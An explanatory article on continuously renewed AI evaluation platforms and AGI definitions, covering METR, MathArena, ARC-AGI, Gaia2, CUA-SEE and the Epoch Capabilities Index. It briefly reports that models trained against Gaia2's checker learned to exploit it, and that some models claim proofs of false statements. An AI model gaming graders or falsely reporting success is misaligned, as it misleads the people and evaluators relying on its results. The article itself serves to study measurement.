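# Continuous evaluation platforms for artificial general intelligence and their limits

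## What an evaluation platform is and what AGI would ask of it

An evaluation platform is a continuously maintained system for testing artificial intelligence. Its operators run many tests on each new AI model, publish the results, and replace tests that are no longer useful. Platforms grew out of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers usually publish once and seldom revisit. Models now improve so fast that a benchmark can stop being useful within a year, and platforms are one response to that. Models are also becoming more general. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Anyone who wants to know how close they are, or whether a new model can do something dangerous, has to rely at least partly on tests.

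### One evaluation, from task to score

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, maintains HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks, most of them about software. *Think Fast* (2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, a sealed-off Linux computer with the necessary files already on it, and a scoring program. One of the public tasks is an exercise in SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. In such exercises, the solver breaks in and recovers a hidden string.

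A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model reads the task and writes a command, then the scaffold runs the command on the Linux machine and passes back the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A model set up to take many steps towards a goal in this way is called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

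The next part is the grader, which in HCAST is a scoring program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure on most tasks. For tasks that no program can score, evaluators use human experts, who are slow and expensive, or a second language model with a marking scheme, whose scores they have to check against the experts' scores.

A pass is more informative if evaluators know how hard the task is for people. To find out, they need a human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same task or the time they took. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR measured human completion times. Professionals in software, machine learning and security worked in the same environment as the agents. They were offered bonuses for finishing and for speed, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. The human time for a task is the geometric mean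 of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Because the calculation excludes failed attempts, it measures how long the task takes someone who completes it, and probably understates how demanding the hardest tasks are. METR estimated the human time for tasks that nobody finished.

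Models also vary from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task and report a rate. They also have to choose which rate to report. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts will care about the first number, while an airline that lets the agent talk to customers should look at the second.

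### What an environment adds

The Linux machine in the METR task is an evaluation environment, which is a simulated or real setting, such as a computer, a website or a game, where a system's actions change what happens next. Errors therefore compound, unlike in a list of independent questions. For example, a file that the agent deletes at step 4 is still missing at step 40.

The grader can also check more than the agent's own report. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. And an environment can leave the system to work out its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes games in which players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The designers can then count how many actions the discovery took, which measures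 learning in a way that a list of questions could hardly match.

But environments are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the designers' intended solution. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs on a command line, found that a task could require a script without stating where to save it, even though the grader checked one particular location. Anthropic advises that, with today's best models, a pass rate of zero over many attempts is most often a sign of a broken task.

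### How a score can mislead

Even a task in good working order can yield a number that people misread, and evaluators have names for the usual reasons.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer distinguishes the best systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 97% on AIME and HMMT, two competitions for mathematically gifted high-school students, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher.

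Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a probable case from an earlier ARC test, which consists of puzzles on coloured grids that the model receives only as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's own colour code, although the prompt did not mention that code. They could not tell how much this familiarity helped the model.

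Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a plain scaffold that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% in a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A mathematics test that checks only the final number gives full marks to a model that has learned to produce correct answers without solving the problems.

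### From benchmark to platform

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that runs the mathematics platform MathArena, draws the clearest distinction between a benchmark and an evaluation platform. A platform has three properties. First, its maintainers add new benchmarks when models have saturated or absorbed the old ones, and retire tasks that are no longer informative. Second, evaluation is ongoing, so a new model gets its results soon after release and under a known protocol, and nobody has to rely on the developer's own figures. Third, a public interface lets outsiders read what the models wrote as well as their total scores. Many benchmarks have a website, and some are occasionally rerun, but a benchmark doesn't require either. Broader platforms include LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, and Artificial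 Analysis, which runs standard benchmarks on them.

When a platform changes its tasks, a score of 80% this year no longer means the same as 80% last year, and someone has to work out how the two scores relate. Running every model on every benchmark is also too expensive, so MathArena's maintainers drop older models and estimate the missing results.

How much a platform should publish is harder to settle. *Beyond Benchmarks* favours publishing problems, outputs and code wherever possible, so that others can reproduce the results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), calls for private test sets that no model can have seen, with an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Published tasks can end up in the next model's training data, but keeping them secret requires the public to trust an auditor. MathArena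 can be open largely because mathematicians keep supplying new competitions and papers. A platform whose tasks take half a year to build can't replace them as quickly, and probably has to keep them secret.

### Which AGI?

MathArena covers one domain, but a platform for AGI would have to cover, in some sense, all of them. What that involves depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either statement, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

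Existing proposals differ. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define AGI by the breadth of human-level performance. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks; higher levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and at the top level the system outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of people fluent in English. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, they call for a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of generating new tasks. Under this definition, testers can refute a claim of AGI fairly easily by finding tasks that people typically manage and the system does not. Confirming a claim takes judgement, because the system has to pass a large majority of the tasks, including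 ones that testers have just added, and Morris and colleagues decline to say how large. The platform would also need skilled people from every field for its baselines, and METR's software tasks alone took hundreds of supervised attempts.

Another approach starts from cognitive abilities rather than tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities, such as working memory and visual processing, taken from the psychology of intelligence testing. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but their list is different, and they compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. A platform built on either list could use far fewer tasks, but each task would have to isolate the ability it targets. A memory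 test is no use if a model can pass it by clever reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, uses a single criterion instead of a list. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. A system that excels at research mathematics but fails a puzzle most people can do would not qualify. The human baseline is therefore modest. For ARC-AGI-3 it came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Under this criterion the platform has to keep looking for tasks that separate people from AI, and a failure to find any is hard to interpret because the designers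 may simply have run out of ideas. ARC Prize did not declare AGI after Astra's near-perfect score. It pointed out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it began planning the next generation of tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) calls these "three quantities", and more testing will not make them converge. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim; the psychometric one and the one based on learning new skills did not. Under a further family, which includes the reference in OpenAI's charter to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", the claim could not be judged without evidence about actual jobs. One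 person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may well be out of date, but the definitions would still disagree on new results.

### Three jobs for one score

Even apart from AGI, people use evaluations for different purposes that they often fail to distinguish. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among these purposes comparing systems on a large scale, giving assurance that a system is safe, and predicting whether future models could cause catastrophic harm.

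Ranking today's models requires equal conditions and tasks of the right difficulty. If a plain scaffold limits every model to a similar degree, the ranking may still be correct.

Ruling out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, is much harder. It requires an upper bound, a justified claim that the system's ability does not exceed a stated level. A success shows that the system has the ability, but a failure may show only that the scaffold was poor, the instruction was ambiguous, or the evaluators gave up too soon. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the complaint that Astra's 99.9% depended on a scaffold that rival developers could not use. That is a reasonable objection to a ranking, and ARC Prize keeps the common scaffold for ranking systems. But the objection is irrelevant to establishing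 what Astra cannot do, and an upper bound based on the 62.7% it scored with the common scaffold would have been far too low.

Predicting the abilities of systems not yet built requires a series of comparable results and some reason to think the pattern will continue. Even specialists get these predictions wrong. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game, but Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of the levels.

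These jobs are very different. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, for example, the results cannot be used to rank the models or extrapolate a trend. They can look like proof that the models lack an ability, but a faulty task could also produce zeros.

Evaluators disagree about whether platforms can do these jobs for systems that approach AGI. Some think they can, as long as their staff renew the tests about as fast as models master them. Others expect every test to stop being useful eventually, and would measure the underlying abilities that let a model succeed at new tasks. A more sceptical group holds that tests can reveal an ability but never rule one out, so safety decisions must not rely on a model's failure at a test. Still others would judge AI systems by the work they do in companies, laboratories and software projects once people depend on the results.

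## The case for tests that are continually renewed

Saturation and contamination wear out fixed tests, but people still have questions about AI, so *Beyond Benchmarks* treats testing as ongoing work that never ends. Chollet and colleagues similarly concluded from running the ARC tests that the most useful benchmarks come from teams that commit to them year after year, look for their flaws and redesign them.

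The argument depends only on a steady supply of tasks that current systems fail, so no single test has to last. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, thinks such tasks are easy to find. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham argued that anyone who spends half a day trying and failing to get an AI system to do a task they want done has found material for a benchmark. Burnham also thinks that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. By Chollet's criterion for AGI, even running out of tests would be informative.

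### One turn of the cycle

Renewing a test starts with finding tasks that current models can't have seen. MathArena first used competitions, because their organisers write new problems every year. Within a year models had mastered most of these, so MathArena added questions based on research papers that mathematicians post on the preprint site arXiv. Each month a language model reads the abstracts of new papers and turns some of the results into questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. It works from abstracts so that the questions concern a paper's main result and not a side calculation. Papers from the first four months of 2026 yielded 103 questions.

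New tasks aren't necessarily hard, so the maintainers also filter some of them against current models. In August 2025 they gave very difficult problems from that year's high-school competitions to the best models of the time. Twelve problems that no model solved became a benchmark called Apex, and 48 that only some models solved became the Apex Shortlist. This is an efficient way to get a difficult test, but it distorts the scores. A problem that a model could usually solve, but happened to get wrong during filtering, stays in the test. The models used for filtering therefore start near zero whatever their real ability, and they would probably score a little higher if tested again.

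The tasks then have to be checked. For the arXiv questions, a language model first checks whether each one is well posed and self-contained, whether the answer follows from earlier work, and whether the paper's authors have relevant expertise. Their expertise matters because many preprints have not yet been peer reviewed, and a false theorem would put a false answer in the marking key. A team member then reviews the remaining questions.

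A wrong setting or a badly configured tool can cause underelicitation, in which a model scores below its actual ability. The maintainers' main safeguard is to reproduce the developer's published result wherever they can, and to withhold their own figures until they have explained any discrepancy. This works for well-known competitions, but developers won't yet have published results for a brand-new benchmark, so the newest tests, which matter most to this approach, get the least protection.

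The maintainers' grading method depends on the task. A program can compare numbers and formulas, and formal proofs can be checked by computer if they are written in a language such as Lean. Ordinary written proofs have to be read and marked by people or language models. The official jury of the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, marked the models' solutions knowing where they came from, while the jury of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition was not told. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), three language models marked first and people then reviewed every solution. The models' joint marks were close to the human reviewers' marks, but not every model's individual marks were. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 86%, compared with the reviewers' 74%, and gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, compared with the reviewers' 47%. A platform that used Gemini as its only marker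 would have published a score for Claude that was 19 percentage points too high.

Finally, the maintainers publish the results, including what each model cost to run, and retire benchmarks that are no longer useful. They still actively maintain only one benchmark from the first version of MathArena, released in 2025: Project Euler, a site that keeps adding mathematical programming problems. Saturated tests can still have minor uses, such as measuring smaller models.

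### What a year of renewal found

In May 2025 the best model on MathArena averaged 45% across the platform's benchmarks. A year later GPT-5.5 averaged 84%. The average depends on which benchmarks the maintainers include, so it doesn't measure the share of mathematics that models can do. If the maintainers swapped a saturated school competition for another test as hard as their Lean benchmark, where the best score is 17%, the average would fall without any change in the models. Scores on single tests show the speed of progress more clearly. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 edition. On Apex, whose problems every model had failed to solve in August 2025, the best score by spring 2026 was 80%.

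Renewal also revealed that some models claim to prove false statements. For the BrokenArXiv benchmark, the maintainers take a statement from a new paper, alter it to make it false, for example by reversing an implication, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it objects or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 38%, although they scored 74% and 67% on ordinary research questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58% of the research questions but passed only 4.5% of the time. For a mathematician who wants a model to check a conjecture, this weakness matters at least as much as olympiad scores, and a platform that only collected harder competitions would not have measured it.

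This is probably the best evidence for the view. It also shows how much depends on the maintainers' imagination, because someone had to think of asking models to prove false statements. MathArena still has no test of whether models can pose good conjectures or work with a mathematician over many exchanges.

### ARC's new formats

ARC Prize renews its tests less often than MathArena but changes them more each time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the principle behind the tests as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object or simple counting. Leaving out language and school subjects is meant to stop developers from raising the score by training a model on more facts.

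The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, consisted of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The test remained difficult for AI for about five years, until OpenAI's reasoning models made progress in late 2024. ARC Prize (2025) released harder puzzles in the same format that March, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on them. The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced puzzles with games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model scored 0.37% at launch. By 2 September, GPT-6 had reached 99.95%.

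The score for a level is the square of the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, capped at 100%. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. A model could in principle finish every game and still score 1%, so the starting figure of 0.37% doesn't mean that models could play almost none of the games. The person used for comparison was also a fairly good player, the second-best of ten newcomers.

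The scaffold also accounts for part of the rise. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, and OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's common scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that with its own settings the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had 30%. ARC Prize defended the common scaffold, but since September it has reported both kinds of result. If the common scaffold stayed the same over the summer, the like-for-like score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still a very large rise for two months.

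So the third version remained hard for the strongest models for a little over five months. It still separates weaker models very well, as a selection from ARC Prize's *Results* for autumn 2026 shows.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
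| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on the oldest test and differ by two points on the second, but they differ by 70 points on the third. Different scaffolds may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. Anyone who had kept using only the grid puzzles would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

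The puzzles are becoming less useful as a test, even for small teams. In ARC Prize's yearly competition, where systems run without internet access, the winning score on the second version of the puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The 2026 winner used open-source AI.

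Some hoped that the third version would serve as a warning as well as a measurement, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described it that way in spring 2026. The scores did rise abruptly, but ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturation would not prove AGI, so the warning was ambiguous even to the test's makers. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate in an open-ended way. Those are important questions, but most people can't do either easily, so it isn't clear that the next version can still follow the principle that defined the series.

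### Environments that testers can reuse

When a test requires an agent to act, building the world around the task is often the most work. A team that builds a simulated phone for one benchmark may have to build another when models master it. Meta's *ARE* (2025) addresses this with reusable parts. An app holds data and gives the agent tools, such as one for sending an email. Several apps, with their contents and rules, make up an environment. Events happen on a schedule whether or not the agent acts. A scenario combines a starting situation, some events and usually a way of checking the outcome.

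In one example, a user asks the agent to request the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent sends the request in a chat app and looks for the reply there, but the mother replies by email. A good agent notices the email, extracts the password and sends it on. Many older environments can't test this because nothing in them changes while the agent thinks.

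Meta used the kit to build Gaia2, a set of 800 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. One person wrote each scenario and its solution, two others solved it without seeing that solution, and a fourth compared the three solutions. The team then looked at how often models succeeded. They suspected a scenario was broken if every attempt failed, and they found several broken ones that the human checks had missed.

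The checker compares the agent's actions with the solution, ignoring those that only look things up, since there are many acceptable ways to do that. Exact details, such as which email the agent answered, have to match, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is equivalent. On 450 runs labelled by people, the checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, against 72% for a language model that received all the criteria at once. It can still be too strict. For example, an agent that sends the right message through the wrong messaging app fails, even if the user wouldn't mind. When Meta used the checker for training, models learned to exploit it, so the team added a check that messages make sense.

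The best model in September 2025, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting, scored 42% overall. Later models have scored higher. That setting made GPT-5 the best model in most categories, but on scenarios with deadlines it scored 0%, because the clock kept running while it reasoned. When the testers counted every action as one second, however long the model had reasoned, it scored 34%.

The kit also lets testers make new tests from old scenarios. Meta took 160 of them and replaced the apps with other AI agents, so the tested agent had to go through those agents for everything. In another version of the same 160, tools failed at random and irrelevant messages kept arriving. The correct final actions stayed the same, so nobody had to write new solutions for these 320 tests. This extends a benchmark with little work, though a model that has seen the original scenarios in training probably has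 an advantage on the variants too.

### Tests that change in response to the agents

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which takes automation further by rewriting both the tasks and their checkers in response to agents' attempts. It starts from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs such as a browser or a spreadsheet. OSWorld's tasks for its core programs covered less than a fifth of the features that Wang and colleagues catalogued.

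In each round, several agents attempt every task. The system sets aside runs that failed for technical reasons, then sorts the tasks by whether all, some or none of the agents can do them. When a task has become too easy, AI agents write a successor that is harder or uses a new feature but keeps the original's central demand. They also keep, change or remove the old checks as needed and add new ones for new requirements. To test the result, one agent writes the checks while another, which can't see them, produces a correctly finished state of the program. Each then audits the other's work.

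Over four rounds, the average score of five agents fell from 60.6% to 47.5%, and the number of steps per attempt rose from 27 to 39. The tasks in the fourth round used 3.65 times as many distinct operations as the original benchmark. To check whether the system had merely found the weak spots of the agents it learned from, Wang and colleagues used only three of the five agents to steer the changes. Between the first and fourth rounds, those three lost 13.4 points on average and the other two lost 12.7, so the tasks seem to have become harder in general.

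The harder tasks were less useful for ranking the agents, however. The five agents' overall scores ranged from 68% to 89% on the original OSWorld tasks, but only from 44% to 54% by the fourth round. The comparison is rough because the scoring had changed to allow partial credit. Wang and colleagues reply that the average hides large differences within individual programs, where the order of the agents sometimes reverses. The limit of 50 steps per task may also explain some of the lower scores. By the end, one agent, Qwen-3.7-Plus, was using 47 steps on average.

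The checkers are the other weak point. On 400 runs by one agent, they agreed with people 84% of the time, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds. That is good for checkers written by AI agents, but a wrong verdict can do more harm in CUA-SEE than in an ordinary benchmark, because the system uses the verdicts to decide what to test next.

CUA-SEE can also focus on one agent, making tasks harder after a clear success and easier after a clear failure until it finds where the agent starts to fail. Wang and colleagues used this method to find that Gemini 3.5 Flash was precise with exact values but struggled to treat many items consistently. Such a finding is more useful to a developer than an average of 49%.

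### Epoch AI's recipe

Even with a system for renewing tests, designers still have to decide what the new ones should be about. For years, reasoning tests usually consisted of text questions that were easy to mark and that an expert could answer in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this format obsolete and proposes that designers give up at least one of its four features.

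Continually renewed tests can stop relying on text. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. In an informal trial, people could do the task in well under half an hour.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is one example of a benchmark that gives up short tasks. A model receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves identically. Programs range from a few dozen lines of code to many millions, so the designers can make the task harder by choosing a bigger one. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, said on the Epoch AI podcast that models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines,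 and guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

Easy marking is harder to give up, because it lets a platform run the same test on every new model. Epoch AI suggests borrowing judges from professions whose members already evaluate each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and Epoch AI would like to see AI systems submit papers to conferences and law reviews, or enter short-story contests. Such judges know what good work looks like, but they work on their own schedule and could hardly mark every new model's output within a week of its release.

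The last option is to drop the requirement that human experts can do the task better than models. Epoch AI has collected unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. It also recommends optimisation problems, such as making numerical software run faster, where a score can keep rising after it passes the human one. Tests of this kind may last longest, but they lose the human baseline, because failing to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved is little evidence of whether a model has reached human level.

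MathArena, Gaia2 and the ARC games already follow parts of this approach. Epoch AI accepts that the new benchmarks will take more time and money than the old ones.

### Do changing tests destroy comparability?

The loss of comparability matters very little for ranking today's models, because they all take the same current test, but it could make tracking progress over several years impossible.

Competitions offer a partial remedy, because the organisers aim for a similar standard every year. A rise from under 5% to 95% between two editions of the same olympiad is far too large to result from easier problems alone. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the 2026 olympiad had only six problems. MathArena's maintainers warn against using their proof competitions to compare models.

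Designers can also hold part of the test constant. In CUA-SEE, each new task keeps the core demand of the task it was based on, and the virtual computers, difficulty scales and rules for validating checkers stay the same from round to round. Alternatively, testers can run the same models on old and new tests and use the overlap to put both on one scale. MathArena's statistical estimates do roughly this. Both methods work best when a test changes gradually. ARC's move from puzzles to games was too abrupt for either, because its designers changed the task and the scoring together, so a score of 60% on the second version can't be compared with 60% on the third.

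Keeping the old test doesn't solve the problem either. Once every leading model scores 98.5%, as on the first ARC test, the scores are still comparable over time but no longer measure further progress. A platform does best to replace its tests in overlapping stages, so that some models take both the old test and the new one before the old one saturates. If a test stays useful for leading models for only five months, as with the ARC games, there isn't much time to arrange that overlap.

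### Openness and secrecy

Fresh questions let MathArena's maintainers work in the open, but the test conditions are less realistic. The arXiv questions come from public papers, so the maintainers turn off web search to prevent models from looking up the answers. They turn off other tools as well, although mathematicians who use AI leave them all on. Freshness is also temporary, since a question from January's papers is new only to a model whose training data ends before those papers appeared.

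ARC Prize relies more on secrecy. The second version of its test came with a public practice set and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses one hidden set to test commercial models, and calls it only "semi-private" because the puzzles have to be sent to the companies' servers. The other is for the competition, where entries run offline.

Even this didn't fully protect the test. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to the puzzles without necessarily having seen the hidden ones, because the public puzzles were similar enough to train on instead. That gave ARC Prize a reason to change the format rather than write another hundred puzzles and guard them better. An experiment with the new games suggests that novelty protects a test, at least for a time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a scaffold that people had built by hand for that game, but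 it scored zero on a new game with the same kind of help.

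## How scores from changing tests are joined into one trend

Some models have taken only an old test, others only its replacement, and a few both. Their scores can go on one chart only after someone has worked out how much harder the new test is. Epoch AI infers this from the models' scores, using a method from educational testing. METR measures how long people need for each task, so it can place a new task on its difficulty scale before any model has tried it.

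### Linking two tests through a shared model

Epoch AI's method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

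When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

Suppose a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on its replacement. The model's ability is one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Its ability is therefore two units above the old test's difficulty, and the formula gives it an expected score of about 88% on the old test. The later model can now go on the same chart as models that took only the old test.

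An inaccurate score on either test distorts the link. If the shared model had been trained on some of the old test's answers and scored 88% instead of 73%, the new test would look three units harder than the old one. Every later model that took only the new test would appear one unit too able compared with earlier models. Using more shared models averages out chance errors, but it doesn't help if most of them were trained on the same leaked answers.

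The formula also shows why a saturated test makes a poor link. An extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 97% to 99%, and a few faulty questions can hide a two-point difference. According to a reader's explanation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, psychometricians draw an item information curve to show how precisely a question measures people at each level of ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

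The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links 41 benchmarks on a single scale. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score poorly on it. Because each definition depends on the other, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, searching for the values that best fit the scores. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, provided that other models' results connect the benchmarks they took.

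Real benchmarks also differ in how sharply scores rise with ability, so Epoch AI multiplies the gap in the formula by a slope for each benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the first ARC test have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but very different slopes. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on the ARC test, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To get from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on the ARC test. A steeper test separates similar models better, but their scores approach the maximum sooner, so a shallower test is more useful for linking models several generations apart.

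In 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty as one reason. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so it does not assume that newer models are more capable.

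A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes scores comparable across benchmarks. This rule is sensible because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about where a model should rank. But it also means that if a new model has mastered nearly every existing benchmark, Epoch AI can't place it until enough harder ones exist.

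Two indexes can also share too few results for their scores to be compared. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the public and internal results overlap so little that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, although both use the same method.

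Joining scores this way assumes that one number describes a model's ability, and the ARC results from autumn 2026 fit that assumption badly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were nearly level on the second ARC test and 70 points apart on the third. The simple formula converts the first gap to about 0.15 units and the second to about 4.6. Scoring and scaffolds account for part of the discrepancy, and a steeper slope could account for some more, but the slope would have to be about thirty times as steep to account for all of it. A single index places each model at a compromise between such results.

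Ranking all tests on a single scale of difficulty works even less well when the scale has to cover people as well as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points to benchmarks that are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. This probably describes models better, but it no longer produces the single trend line that made the original index attractive for tracking progress.

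### Difficulty measured in human time

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and placed them on one scale, based on how long the tasks take humans. Tasks in the shortest set take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, HCAST covers most of the range above that, and the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are meant to take an expert a full working day.

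METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from two to four. In a form convenient for working by hand, the curve is:

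P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(slope × log₂(task length / horizon)))

This is the item response theory formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has about a 23% chance of success on a 240-minute task, because the task is two doublings longer than the horizon, which makes the exponent 1.2. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, because an 80% chance of success requires an exponent of −1.39, reached about 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes. If the slope were 1.2, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a good deal in reliability.

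The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A 50% chance of success at a given length is an average over very different tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

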